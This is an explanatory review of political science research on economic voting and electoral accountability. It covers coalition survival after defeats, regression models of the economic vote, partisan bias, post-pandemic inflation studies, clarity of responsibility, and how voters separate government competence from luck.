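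If turnovers improve results by changing who governs, executive turnovers should have larger effects than electoral ones. Marx and colleagues estimate that executive turnovers raise economic performance by 0.37 standard deviations and overall performance by 0.34, both somewhat more than electoral turnovers do. Unemployment falls by 0.81 standard deviations, or nearly two percentage points, while growth again barely changes. These estimates rest on the assumption that a defeat affects results only by putting another party in charge, but a government that loses its lead and stays in office may also change how it governs.

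Voters' leverage in these systems therefore depends on whether a governing party that loses votes also loses policy-making power, a link that is largely direct in presidential elections. Kam, Bertelli and Held (2020) study this link in *The Electoral System, the Party System and Accountability in Parliamentary Government*.

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, each party's seats match its share of the vote, and the Left and the Center govern together with 58 seats. The economy does badly, and voters blame the Center, which loses two-fifths of its support.

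| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats before the election | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| Seats after the election | 40 | 12 | 48 |
| If the Center stays with the Left | In government | In government | In opposition |
| If the Center joins the Right | In opposition | In government | In government |

No party has a majority, so the Center will stay in office unless the Left and the Right agree to govern together. If the coalition partners divide 20 cabinet posts in proportion to their seats, the Center's share drops from seven to five if it stays with the Left, or to four if it joins the Right. But neither partner can pass a law without it. If the Center switches sides, the Left loses office despite gaining votes, while the Center, which voters meant to punish, stays in. Germany's Social Democrats are a milder example, since they remained in government as a junior partner after their defeat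 in 2025.

A study of vote shares would show that voters punished the Center heavily here, but a count of electoral turnovers would not include this election because the Right had the most seats both times.

If the Center had promised before the election to govern only with the Left, its place in government would instead depend on the two parties' joint majority, which has shrunk to 52 seats. If the Right had taken three more seats from them, both would have lost power. Kam, Bertelli and Held find this contrast in real parliaments. Proportional electoral systems hold governments to account as well as majoritarian ones do when parties form two opposing blocs, but they do worse when the blocs are weak, because governing parties then have more possible coalitions that would keep them in power.

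## The economic vote

Coalition bargaining can keep a party in office after it loses votes. Research on why voters desert governing parties has concentrated on the economy. In *Economic Determinants of Electoral Outcomes*, Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier (2000) counted more than 300 articles and books on the subject. These share the hypothesis that people vote for the government if the economy is doing all right and against it otherwise.

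The economic vote measures how much support for the incumbent changes with the economy. Researchers estimate it from election results or surveys.

### Two regressions

With election results, the basic regression is

ΔV = a + b₁G + b₂P + b₃U + ε.

Here ΔV is the change in the incumbent's share of the vote since the last election, G is economic growth, P is inflation and U is the change in the unemployment rate, all in percentage points. The coefficient b₁ is the number of points of vote share associated with one extra point of growth when P and U stay the same, and it should be positive. The coefficients for inflation and unemployment, b₂ and b₃, should be negative. The constant a is the incumbent's expected gain or loss when G, P and U are all zero, and ε covers everything else, such as scandals and wars.

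Many economic voting models leave out either growth or unemployment, because the two move together so closely that researchers can't separate their effects using only a few elections.

The survey version starts from a question such as whether business conditions are better or worse than a year ago. If E is 1 for "better", 0 for "the same" and −1 for "worse", the chance that a person votes for the incumbent is

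Pr(incumbent) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βE + γZ))).

Z stands for the voter's other characteristics, above all party loyalty, and γ for their effects. The constant α is the baseline, and β measures how strongly the vote follows the person's view of the economy. The formula keeps the result between 0 and 1, so the same β changes the probability more for some voters than for others. If β is 0.4, a one-step improvement in E raises a wavering voter's chance of supporting the incumbent from 50% to 60%, but a loyal supporter's only from 90% to 93%. Averaging these changes over everyone in the survey gives an economic vote in percentage points.

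Defeat rates depend on how close elections are as well as on how voters respond to the economy, so neither regression determines who wins. Suppose that the slope b₁ is one and growth is three points lower than it would otherwise have been. In a two-party contest, the government loses three points to its opponent, and its lead shrinks by six. A government that was heading for a 51–49 win now loses 48–52, but one that was heading for 55–45 still wins 52–48. In general, the incumbent loses if the slope times the shortfall in growth is more than half the lead it would otherwise have had. Even with a slope of 0.2, the same three-point shortfall would defeat a government that was heading for a one-point win.

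### How large the effect is

*Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964* (Kramer, 1971) was the first major attempt to measure how the economy affects votes. Its models accounted for close to two-thirds of the variation in the vote for the US House of Representatives. Growth in real income per person mattered most, and unemployment and inflation had little effect of their own. When Kramer later corrected an error in the data, inflation appeared to matter too.

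The economist George Stigler objected that Kramer's results depended on his choice of variables and years. In *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, Burdekin (1985) answered by applying Kramer's model to the 18 presidential elections from 1916 to 1984. The president's party gained about 1.1 percentage points of the vote for each point of growth in the election year and lost about 0.5 for each point of inflation over the previous two years.

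The 1980 election shows how the estimate works. The model starts from a Democratic base vote of 47.7% and adds 2 points because Jimmy Carter was a sitting president. It then subtracts 0.3 points because the economy shrank by 0.3%, and 4.7 points for inflation of 9.3%. It predicts 44.7%, which is what Carter received. The model does worse in close contests and predicts the wrong winner in 1948, 1960, 1968 and 1976.

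Burdekin also left out three consecutive elections at a time and found no significant change in the relationship, although the change came close to significance for some groups. This partly answers Stigler. Burdekin had first tried 15 variables and kept the growth measure that fitted best, which tends to overstate how well a model fits when it has only 18 elections to explain.

The economist Ray Fair has used a similar equation to forecast presidential elections since 1980. In the version that PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation* gives, the Democratic share of the two-party vote is

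V = 48.06 + 0.673GI − 0.721PI + 0.792ZI + political terms.

G is growth per person in the first three quarters of the election year, and P is inflation over the 15 quarters before the election. Z is the number of those 15 quarters in which growth per person exceeded an annual rate of 3.2%. I is 1 when a Democrat is president and −1 when a Republican is, so that a good economy helps whichever party holds the White House. The political terms adjust for factors such as whether the president is running again and how long the president's party has been in power.

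For 2024, Fair predicted 49.5% for the Democrats, and they received 49.3%. *Vote Equations* explains that fairly good growth helped them and high inflation hurt them about as much. Based on the equation's inflation coefficient, inflation 0.7 points lower would have raised the prediction to 50%. But the equation's standard error is about three points, so coming within 0.2 points was partly luck.

Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier report two larger slopes, one from Robert Erikson and one from Lewis-Beck's own work with Charles Tien.

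| Estimate | US presidential elections | Measure of growth | Vote points per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burdekin, with Kramer's model | 1916–1984 | Output in the election year | 1.1 |
| Fair | Latest version | Output per person, first three quarters of the election year | 0.7 |
| Erikson | 1948–1984 | Disposable income per person, weighted over 15 quarters | 2.8 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 1952–1992 | Output over half a year, not annualized | 1.8 |

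Much of the disagreement comes from the units. An extra point of output in half a year is roughly two points at an annual rate, so Lewis-Beck and Tien's slope amounts to about 0.9 per annual point. Erikson's measure covers nearly a whole term, and an extra point of growth sustained that long makes people much better off than an extra point for a few months. A slope of about one is a reasonable summary of the American estimates for growth around the election year, but these estimates are not independent because they cover many of the same elections.

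All these equations assume that a good economy helps whoever governs. Lubos Pastor, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputes this in comments for a Kent Clark Center poll of economists. He and Pietro Veronesi argue that a strong economy favors Republicans and a weak one favors Democrats, in which case a slump could help a Democratic president. Other economists on the panel expected voters to punish a slump more than they reward a boom, because people feel losses more than equal gains. If they are right, a regression with a single slope would understate the votes an incumbent loses in a recession and overstate the votes gained in a recovery.

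Evidence from other countries relies more on surveys. In *The Economic Vote*, Duch and Stevenson use a quarter-century of data from 18 countries. They treat the economic vote as voters using the economy to judge who would manage it well. In their account, a strong economic vote is a sign that voters are selecting competent leaders more than punishing poor performance.

### The nation's economy or one's own

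Voters might punish a government because the national economy is doing badly or because their own finances are. Political scientists call the first sociotropic voting and the second pocketbook voting. A regression on national results cannot separate them, since a recession lowers national growth and many household incomes at once. Researchers can use surveys to ask voters about both the national economy and their own finances.

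*From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes* describes a consensus that voters respond mainly to the national economy and only weakly to their own finances. Even supporters of this view have found it surprising, because losing a job or struggling to pay bills is much more vivid than a growth figure.

Voters who judge the government by the national economy need not be altruistic. One household's income depends on promotions, illnesses and how well a single employer does, so it is poor evidence of the government's performance. National figures average out most of that luck. In Ferejohn's model, voters also have more control over incumbents when they vote on national conditions.

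The survey evidence for the consensus is weaker than it looks. Everyone interviewed in a national survey is living in the same economy, so if some call it better and others worse, the difference must come from what they know, where they live or which party they like. Personal finances do differ, but most of those differences have nothing to do with the government. A survey can therefore exaggerate how much people vote on the national economy and understate how much they respond to personal losses that the government caused. Kramer was among those who challenged the consensus on statistical grounds.

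Data on presidential approval over many years avoid part of this problem, but they give imprecise estimates. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier report a model by Erikson and colleagues of quarterly approval ratings from 1954 to 1996. Expectations about national business conditions had a clear effect, with a coefficient of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.03. The coefficient for expectations about family finances was larger, at 0.11, but its standard error of 0.09 was too large for the effect to be statistically significant at the usual level.

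Researchers also disagree about whether voters respond to past economic conditions or to expected ones. Helmut Norpoth found that past business conditions affected presidential approval and expectations did not, while Erikson and colleagues found the reverse in largely the same data. One reason is that people's views of the past year and of the next are hard to tell apart, because the two have a correlation of 0.84. The dispute matters for accountability because voters who consider only the future may forgive a bad record if they expect better times.

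### When partisans see different economies

A more serious problem with surveys is that people's votes may shape their views of the economy instead of the other way round. For example, a survey might include 50 voters who always support the governing party and 50 who always support the opposition. Of the government's supporters, 40 say the economy has improved and 10 say it has got worse. Of the opposition's supporters, 10 say it has improved and 40 say it has got worse. The government then gets the votes of 80% of those who see an improvement and 20% of those who see a decline. This 60-point gap appears even though the economy has not changed anyone's vote.

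An analyst could remove the gap in this example by comparing people who support the same party. But surveys measure loyalty crudely, and someone who leans only slightly towards a party may still judge the economy in a way that favors it. Stevenson and Duch (2013) consider it established that economic perceptions depend on factors that also strongly affect the vote.

Views of inflation differ by party. In a survey just before the 2024 US election, Republicans reported significantly higher price rises over the past year than Democrats did (Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg 2025, *Inflation and Incumbent Support*). Party also affects expectations. Democrats' inflation expectations stayed firmly anchored during the Covid years (Binder, Kamdar and Ryngaert 2024, *Partisan Expectations and COVID-Era Inflation*).

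It is less clear how much of the economic vote this bias explains. If party loyalty largely determined what people said about the economy, a change of president should reverse many of their answers. Ang, Reeves and colleagues tested this in *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* (2022), using eight waves of a survey of the same Americans between September 2016 and January 2018. They compared each person's answers before and after Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama. Republicans became more positive about the economy and Democrats more negative, but the shifts were modest, and most people's views were stable.

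Ang and colleagues conclude that partisanship does not seriously undermine presidential accountability. Their design shows the effect of a change of president much better than a single survey does, but it covers only one handover and leaves out any difference between the parties that stays the same whoever is president. A small bias can also distort the estimates considerably if the true economic vote is small.

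Some partisans desert their party over its record. In *When Partisan Loyalty and Performance Evaluations Conflict*, De Geus (2017) studied Americans whose view of the economy clashed with their party loyalty in the 1992, 2000 and 2004 elections. They responded to how well the government had managed the economy, though those with strong loyalties responded least. Voters were also less likely to hold their own party to account when an election's partisan stakes were high.

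That suggests polarization should weaken the economic vote, and recent American work mostly supports this. Aytaç and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Moreira, which used county results and voter surveys from the 1992 to 2020 presidential elections and found that voters became less likely to reward or punish the incumbent for the economy as polarization rose. They also cite Diana Mutz and Edward Mansfield, who found that people with a worse view of inflation were no more likely to abandon the Democrats in the 2022 congressional elections. Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth found a link between perceived inflation and the vote that year, but none between people's measured exposure to inflation and the vote, a pattern that partisan bias would produce.

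A weaker economic vote does not necessarily make governments safer, because a few responsive voters can decide an election between two evenly matched blocs. If polarization halves the effect of the economy on the incumbent's vote but also halves the incumbent's typical lead, the same slump will still remove the same governments.

### Prices and pay

Inflation after the pandemic gave researchers a new test of economic voting, since prices rose sharply in countries where most voters had little recent experience of inflation. Many commentators blamed it for incumbents' defeats in 2024. Three recent studies examine its effects in very different ways, and their results only partly agree.

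Aytaç and colleagues ran an experiment to avoid the problem of partisan perceptions. They preregistered their hypothesis and methods, and surveyed 3,002 Americans between October 24 and November 1, 2024. Some respondents said how much prices had risen before they rated the Biden–Harris administration, and the others rated it first. Nobody received any information about inflation, so the groups differed only in whether the subject was fresh in their minds when they gave their ratings.

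When respondents thought about prices first, their average approval fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 (p < 0.01). Their confidence in the Democratic leadership's handling of the economy fell from 4.8 to 4.5 (p < 0.05). The effects were slightly smaller after adjusting for party, education and other characteristics.

Republicans did not react, probably because 63% of them already gave the administration the lowest rating. The share giving the highest rating dropped from 25% to 17% among Democrats, and the share giving the lowest rose from 22% to 28% among independents. These results fit the idea that polarization stops some voters from responding to the economy while others still do.

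Approval dropped by 0.56 in the South Atlantic states, where prices had risen by more than 22% in four years, but by only 0.08 in the Middle Atlantic states, where they had risen by about 19%. This difference counts against the explanation that a question about any unpopular subject would have lowered approval.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that inflation can reduce support for a government, but it cannot show how many votes the Democrats lost because of inflation. Aytaç and colleagues measured approval, not votes, and they changed how much people thought about inflation rather than how much they had experienced. By late October, many people in the comparison group would also have heard a lot about prices from the campaign.

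Inflation also differs from a loss of income, because wages may rise faster than prices. Suppose prices in one county rise by 22% and wages by 24%, while in another prices rise by 18% and wages by 14%. The first county has more inflation, but its workers can buy nearly 2% more than before, while workers in the second can buy over 3% less. The government should do worse in the first county if voters punish inflation, but worse in the second if they punish lost buying power.

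*Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* (Riaño and Trebbi, 2026) finds that falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than rising prices did. It uses US county data on family budget costs, incomes and votes between 2021 and 2024, and compares counties within the same state to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole state equally. Even after accounting for its effect on purchasing power, inflation still had some connection with the presidential vote, so voters may resent high prices even when their pay keeps up.

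Other local comparisons give conflicting results. EIG's *An inflation puzzle of the 2024 election* found that the shift to the Republicans was largely uniform and unrelated to local inflation. PsyPost's *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse* reports that Patrick Flavin, a political scientist at Baylor University, found the opposite. The US government doesn't publish inflation figures for counties, so researchers have to construct substitutes, and differences between these may explain some of the conflict.

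A uniform shift is also compatible with a large inflation effect. If voters everywhere reacted to national prices, or to national news about them, all counties would shift together and comparing them would show no effect. Riaño and Trebbi's result likewise helps explain why some places shifted more than others, but not why the whole country shifted.

In *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024) cover a much longer period, with 365 elections in 18 advanced economies between 1948 and 2023. An inflation surprise is the difference between actual inflation and the forecast made a year earlier. If forecasters expected 3% and prices rose by 5%, the surprise is two percentage points. For each election, they add up the surprises since the previous election and adjust for actual inflation, growth and financial crises.

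Their main outcome is the vote for extremist and populist parties, not the vote against the government. A surprise of 10 points raises that vote by about 1.7 points, or 15%, roughly as much as a financial crisis does. Each point of surprise adds 0.28 points when real wages have grown more slowly than the country's average, and a statistically insignificant 0.13 when they have kept up. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ, but the gap is in the same direction as in the American county results.

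Federle and colleagues find a much smaller effect on incumbents. In 352 elections, an inflation surprise of 10 points raised the chance that the opposition gained votes by about one percentage point, but with the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 20. Because the test compares countries with one another, it also cannot detect a reaction that all of them shared in the same year, such as a general revolt against governments after the pandemic. The result is therefore inconclusive and does not contradict the American experiment.

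About 95% of the incumbents in the data were centrist, and discontented voters could turn to radical parties as well as the main opposition. If economic disappointment sends voters to a party that the others refuse to govern with, the government may lose support without becoming much easier to replace, which a simple measure of economic voting would miss.

### What the slope leaves out

A strong economic vote shows that enough voters are willing to change sides over the economy, or something closely connected with it, to affect the election result. It does not show that the government caused the economic conditions they are voting on, or that another government would do better. Growth, for instance, barely changed after the narrow defeats that Marx and colleagues studied.

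The slope also measures only part of a government's incentive to manage the economy well, which depends too on how much its policies can change growth. If good policy adds d points of growth, and each point of growth adds b points to the government's vote share, good policy adds b × d points to its vote share.

| Slope (b) | Growth that good policy can add (d) | Votes that good policy earns |
|---|---|---|
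| 1 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Voters in the last row respond five times as strongly as those in the middle row, but their government gains only half as much from governing well. Someone who looked only at the slopes would conclude that the government in the last row was under much more pressure to perform.

A weak slope is just as hard to interpret. Loyal partisans may vote the same way whatever happens, in which case the government has little to fear from a bad record. Voters may instead care more about war, abortion or corruption, and hold the government to account for those. Or they may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the government was not responsible for the state of the economy.

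## Clarity of responsibility

Studies comparing countries had long found an economic vote in some places and periods but not in others. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, argued that the results varied because earlier work had neglected politics. Voters know whom to blame for a slump where one party plainly runs economic policy, so they should punish the government more heavily there than where several parties and institutions share the decisions.

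### Five ways to blur responsibility

Powell and Whitten built an index from five features of a country's legislature and government. Each makes it harder for voters to place blame.

| Feature | How it blurs responsibility |
|---|---|
| Governing parties lack voting discipline | Bills can fail because of rebels on the government's own side |
| Opposition parties share in the work of committees | Laws are partly the opposition's doing |
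| The opposition controls a second chamber | It can block or amend what the government proposes |
| The government lacks a majority | It needs votes from parties outside the government |
| Several parties govern together | Each partner can blame the others |

Responsibility is clearest when a disciplined party governs alone with a majority and the opposition has little say in making laws. Party discipline and the committee system usually last for decades, but whether one party governs alone and whether it has a majority can change at any election.

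Powell and Whitten studied elections in 19 industrialized democracies between 1969 and 1988. They found, as Larsen (2017) reports in *Power Reveals*, that growth and inflation affected support for the government more where the index showed high clarity. Where clarity was low, they found no sign that voters held the governing parties responsible for the economy.

The hypothesis adds one term to the economic vote regression. In its simplest form,

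ΔV = a + bG + cC + d(G × C) + ε,

where ΔV is the change in the government's vote share, G is growth, and C is 1 for high clarity and 0 for low. A point of growth is worth b points of the vote when clarity is low and b + d when it is high, so the hypothesis is that d is positive. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.8, a two-point fall in growth costs a coalition 0.4 points of the vote and a single-party government 2 points.

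### Later tests

In 1999, Guy Whitten and Harvey Palmer extended the analysis to 142 elections, but they acknowledged that even this was too few to separate the effects of different institutions. For example, if countries with disciplined parties also tend to have single-party governments, it is hard to tell which of the two strengthens the economic vote.

Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000), in *Is ‘Clarity of Responsibility’ Important for Economic Voting?*, challenged the original result. They ran a near-replication of the study, then tried other economic indicators, other vote measures and more recent elections, and compared single-party governments with coalitions. Larsen lists their work among several studies suggesting that some of the five features matter little.

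The index may have relied too heavily on long-standing institutions. Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) therefore built a new index that added shorter-term conditions, so that clarity could vary within a country over time. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, divided the concept into institutional clarity, which depends on how formal rules divide power between branches and levels of government, and government clarity, which depends on how cohesive the incumbent is. Using surveys from 27 European countries, they found that voters' ability to hold governments to account for the economy and public services depended mainly on whether there was an identifiable, cohesive incumbent, and that formal rules had no direct effect.

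Voters seem able to tell who influences policy even in complicated governments, which may be why the rules matter so little. Steelman summarizes seven surveys that David Fortunato and colleagues ran in Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Respondents credited parties in the cabinet with more influence over policy than parties outside it, the prime minister's party with the most, and larger parties with more than smaller ones. Danes also distinguished junior coalition partners from parties that only support the government from outside, but British respondents, who have seldom lived under a coalition, did not.

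The largest test is also the least favorable to the hypothesis. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, pooled 474 elections in OECD countries and built two indices, one of institutional rules and one of how power was distributed. The effect of growth on the vote did not vary significantly with either index, although there were some signs that it differed between high and low clarity.

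Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck also criticize the usual method of running separate regressions for high-clarity and low-clarity elections, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups do not differ significantly. Lewis-Beck's own work provides an example. In *Economic Voting in Latin America*, he and Melody Valdini found that a point of growth was worth 1.03 points of the vote in the first round of presidential elections (standard error 0.44) and 0.27 in the second (standard error 0.63). Only the first estimate is significant, and they conclude that the economic vote disappears in the second round. But the gap between the estimates is 0.76, and its standard error would be about 0.77 if they were independent, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

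The null result from 474 elections does not rule out a modest effect of clarity, but a difference as stark as the one Powell and Whitten reported should have been easier to find in a sample that large.

The more favorable European result also has a weakness, because it comes from surveys. According to Larsen, Evan Parker-Stephen argues that clear responsibility makes partisans more biased about the economy. When one party obviously runs economic policy, its supporters have more reason to say the economy is doing well, and its opponents have more reason to say it is doing badly. The economic vote then looks stronger even if nobody has changed their vote. This objection does not apply to studies that use official growth figures, such as Powell and Whitten's or Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck's.

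None of these comparisons shows that clarity itself causes the difference, since countries with single-party governments differ from others in many ways. In "Incumbent Tenure Crowds out Economic Voting", Larsen also doubts that more government power always means a stronger economic vote. A government's influence over economic results grows with its time in office, but so does what voters know about it. After a government's first year, a voter who weighs every year equally bases the whole judgment on one result. After eight years, the latest result makes up only an eighth of the judgment.

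### Presidents in Latin America

Several of Powell and Whitten's features make little sense in a presidential system, where voters choose the head of government directly. In *Electoral Accountability and the Variety of Democratic Regimes*, Hellwig and Samuels (2008) compared elections in 75 countries and found that regime type itself affects how far voters can reward or punish incumbents.

Valdini and Lewis-Beck looked for features that clarify responsibility in Latin America, using 93 presidential elections in 18 countries since the early 1980s. They argue that responsibility there lies more with the president than with parties, which are often short-lived. In their clearest evidence, the governing party gained 1.9 points for each point of economic growth when the president could run again, but practically nothing (about −0.1) when a term limit barred the president from running. In Barro's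 model, the threat of defeat does not restrain a politician in a known final term. A party that hoped to stay in power might restore that restraint by disciplining the president, but these results suggest that voters do not hold the party responsible for a term-limited president's economic record.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Valdini and Lewis-Beck expected powerful regional governments to blur responsibility and weaken the economic vote. Instead, a point of growth added 0.5 points to the vote where regions had no authority and about 1.5 halfway up a 12-point scale of regional power. Growth also had a larger effect on the vote where the media were less free, though voters there should find it harder to learn who was responsible. Neither the size of the president's party in the legislature nor the president's formal powers over legislation made a significant difference.

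Their result on the timing of elections is doubtful. They conclude that growth matters most when voters choose the president and the legislature on the same day, and calculate that a point of growth is then worth 5.8 points of the vote. Their scale for timing, C, runs from 0 if the two elections never coincide to 2 if they always do, and their coefficients imply that a point of growth is worth

2.08 − 0.89C

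points of the vote. That is 2.1 points when the elections never coincide and 0.3 when they always do, the reverse of their conclusion. They reach 5.8 by including 5.5 points that go with simultaneous elections whatever the economy does. The conclusion would follow only if the scale actually ran in the opposite direction from the one they describe. It may still be correct, because Samuels (2004), in *Presidentialism and Accountability for the Economy in Comparative Perspective*, also found that voters punish presidents' parties more when the elections coincide.

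### Losing votes and losing office

All these studies measure votes. If accountability requires voters to be able to remove a government, studies should test whether a bad economy causes it to lose power. Samuels and Hellwig (2010), in *Elections and Accountability for the Economy*, compared three outcomes: the incumbent party's share of the vote, its share of seats and whether it kept control of the government. They found that changes of party control were more likely where clarity of responsibility was low.

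In *Reconciling Representation and Accountability*, Ganghof describes how Samuels and Hellwig studied parliamentary systems. They counted clarity as high when a single party had a majority, tracked how the prime minister's party fared, and measured the economy by growth in GDP per person.

| Outcome for the prime minister's party | Effect of growth when clarity is high | Effect of growth when clarity is low |
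|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Not significant | Significant |
| Seat share | Significant | Significant |
| Control of government | Not significant | Significant |

The finding is therefore about how governments fare given the state of the economy, not just that coalitions fall more often. Results for presidential and semi-presidential systems were similar. Samuels and Hellwig conclude that anyone who wants governments' survival to depend on economic and social conditions should favor institutions that produce *low* clarity of responsibility.

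The table alone can't fully support that recommendation. Finding a significant effect in one column and not in the other does not establish that the two effects differ, the same problem Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck identified. But if Powell and Whitten's hypothesis applied to control of government as well as to votes, the strongest effects on control should appear where clarity of responsibility is high, and they do not.

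A government can lose votes without losing power because the institutions that produce single-party governments also help keep them in office. Britain's Labour Party fell from 41% of the vote in 2001 to 35% in 2005, but it still won 55% of the seats, down from 63%, and stayed in government. A hypothetical comparison shows how a government can face a larger economic vote than another and still be less likely to lose power.

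| | Single-party government | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Vote before the slump | 44% | 52% |
| Seats before the slump | 58% | 52% |
| Votes lost because of the slump | 5 points | 3 points |
| Vote after the slump | 39% | 49% |
| Seats after the slump | 53% | 49% |
| Majority | Kept | Lost |

Voters here punish the single-party government more heavily than the coalition, as Powell and Whitten would expect. Yet only the coalition loses its majority, because its share of seats matches its share of votes and its majority was small.

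Ganghof points out that the British example depends partly on the Liberal Democrats having gained more from Labour's losses than the Conservatives did. In a two-party contest, the same electoral system might have turned a modest swing into a change of government.

A coalition that loses its majority may also survive by finding another partner. In multiparty democracies, the same government returned unchanged after 44% of elections and a completely new one replaced it after only 17%, according to figures from G. Bingham Powell's later work quoted in Martin and Stevenson (2010). In the remaining 39%, some governing parties stayed and others left. Samuels and Hellwig would record a change of control if the prime minister's party lost office, even if its partners remained. Defenders of clarity can reply that voters have properly punished a government only when every governing party loses office,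 which is more likely when there are few parties.

Agreements between parties before an election might offer voters some of both. Powell ranks majority coalitions formed in this way just below single-party majorities for clarity, because the parties have publicly committed to each other. The idea is also consistent with Kam, Bertelli and Held's finding that proportional systems work as well as majoritarian ones when parties form two blocs.

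José Antonio Cheibub and Adam Przeworski's study of democracies between 1950 and 1990 also casts doubt on any link between the economy and survival in office. Maloy reports that only one of their economic variables, a measure related to unemployment, affected whether governments survived, and its effect was modest. They then looked only at disciplined, single-party majorities, where clarity of responsibility was highest, and still found no economic effect. Their count included leaders who lost office for reasons other than elections, such as term limits or a cabinet reshuffle, which may have hidden some effect of elections.

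Individual politicians can also escape blame that voters have correctly placed on their party. Maloy describes research on Poland in the 1990s by Jakub Zielinski and colleagues, who found that members of parliament from governing parties were less likely to win re-election when unemployment had risen. Those who had switched parties before the election avoided the penalty. About a third of the incumbents who ran again used a new party label.

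### Who decided, and whether anyone could have decided otherwise

Voters can be clear about who made a decision but not about whether anyone could have decided otherwise, or vice versa. Polish voters who lost track of a politician lacked clarity about who made the decisions. They might also have wondered whether any Polish government could have kept unemployment down.

Powell and Whitten refer to "the coherence and control the government can exert" over policy, but their five features measure only its coherence and its control relative to other politicians in the same country. They do not measure how much the government and those politicians together can affect growth or inflation.

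Larsen treats clarity of responsibility and power over policy outcomes as interchangeable. As an illustration, Larsen contrasts a British prime minister, who can rely on a majority to pass a law in a crisis, with an American president, who has to bargain with Congress. The example works for passing laws, but a law that passes may still fail to rescue the economy. Larsen's next example is of governments in open economies that struggle to hold off a global recession, a limit on power that the index leaves out.

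Duch and Stevenson's theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that voters should give the economy less weight when it depends less on the government's decisions, because it then reveals less about the government's competence. This is a reason to expect a weaker economic vote where governments have little control over the economy, but not where a coalition has a great deal of control and voters can tell roughly which party did what.

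In 1997, within a week of winning a large majority, Britain's Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers no longer made the decisions that most directly affect inflation, but the index would give Britain the same score before and after the change, because the same disciplined party still governed alone and none of the five features had changed.

The government kept some responsibility for prices. It had chosen to hand over the power, it still set the inflation target, and Parliament could take the power back. Voters could reasonably judge it on all of that, and on its taxes and spending, but much less on any particular rise in interest rates. A single-party government in the euro area could get the highest possible score for clarity even though it has given up more. A central bank shared with other countries sets its interest rates, and no ordinary national law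 can reverse the arrangement.

Such arrangements may well reduce what voters gain by changing the government, since Marx and colleagues found that incumbents' narrow defeats lowered inflation less where the central bank was more independent.

Voters can partly grasp how much influence their government has over results. Larsen cites several studies in which people held their government more responsible for results where political and economic institutions gave it more power over those results. People may do this without having studied the institutions, since news coverage and political debate tend to concentrate on matters that governments can influence. The coalition surveys that Steelman summarizes asked how influence was divided among parties, so they do not test this understanding. A survey could test it by asking how different inflation would have been under another government.

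A further possibility is that the government had a choice but the opposition would have made the same one. Ganghof attributes this point to Anthony McGann, whose example is a decision to go to war that both main parties support. Voters then know whom to blame but have nobody better to elect, unless a new party can win seats. Nascimento da Silva observes in *Clarity of Alternatives* that research on economic voting has paid more attention to whether voters can tell who is responsible than to whether they see policy differences between parties.

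Leaving out the second kind of clarity can mislead researchers in either direction. If British voters had noticed the change in 1997 and stopped blaming ministers for inflation, the economic vote would have been weak under a high-clarity government. That would count as evidence against Powell and Whitten, even though the voters had reasoned as the theory predicts. If voters had not noticed the change and had kept punishing ministers for inflation, the result would have counted as evidence for the hypothesis. Many rich countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, so a large pool of elections probably includes high-clarity governments with very different amounts of control over the economy. That could be one reason Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck found so little difference between high and low clarity.

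## Voting on results the government did not cause

Growth in any year depends partly on the government and partly on outside events such as harvests, oil prices and recessions abroad, but voters see only the total. A careful voter would treat growth as a clue to the government's performance and rely on it less in countries where outside events affect the economy more, but many voters do not seem to make this adjustment.

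### Separating competence from luck

Let y be the gap between this year's growth and its usual level. It has two parts,

y = c + e,

where c is the government's contribution and e is everything else. Suppose that each averages zero over the long run, that they vary independently, and that both follow a bell curve. The voter wants to know c but sees only y, and so estimates c by multiplying y by some weight w. The average squared error of that estimate is

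(1 − w)² Var(c) + w² Var(e),

where Var means variance, the square of the standard deviation. The first term is the error from overlooking real competence, and it shrinks as the weight rises. The second is the error from mistaking luck for competence, and it grows. Their sum is smallest when

w = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e)).

The best weight is therefore the control share, the part of the variation in a result that comes from what governments do.

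If both standard deviations are 1, the weight is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If luck has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9 and the weight drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. When growth is two points above normal, the voter should credit the government with 1.0 point in the first economy and 0.2 points in the second. The voter can be about 92% sure that the first government did better than average, but only 58% sure about the second.

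Using the wrong weight can be worse than ignoring the economy, as the average squared errors show.

| Weight on growth | Error when luck has a standard deviation of 1 | Error when luck has a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

In the second economy, a voter who still gives growth a weight of 0.5 makes an error two and a half times as large as a voter who ignores growth. Even the ideal weight of 0.1 reduces the error by only a tenth compared with ignoring growth, because growth there provides so little information.

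This formula underlies Duch and Stevenson's view that the economy deserves less weight where the government has less control over it. *Context and the Economic Vote* (2005) starts from a model by Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal in which voters anticipate economic policy and so cancel out its effect on growth. Parties then differ only in competence, which lasts from one term to the next but which voters cannot observe separately from outside shocks. Voters weigh what they infer about competence from the economy against whatever else they care about.

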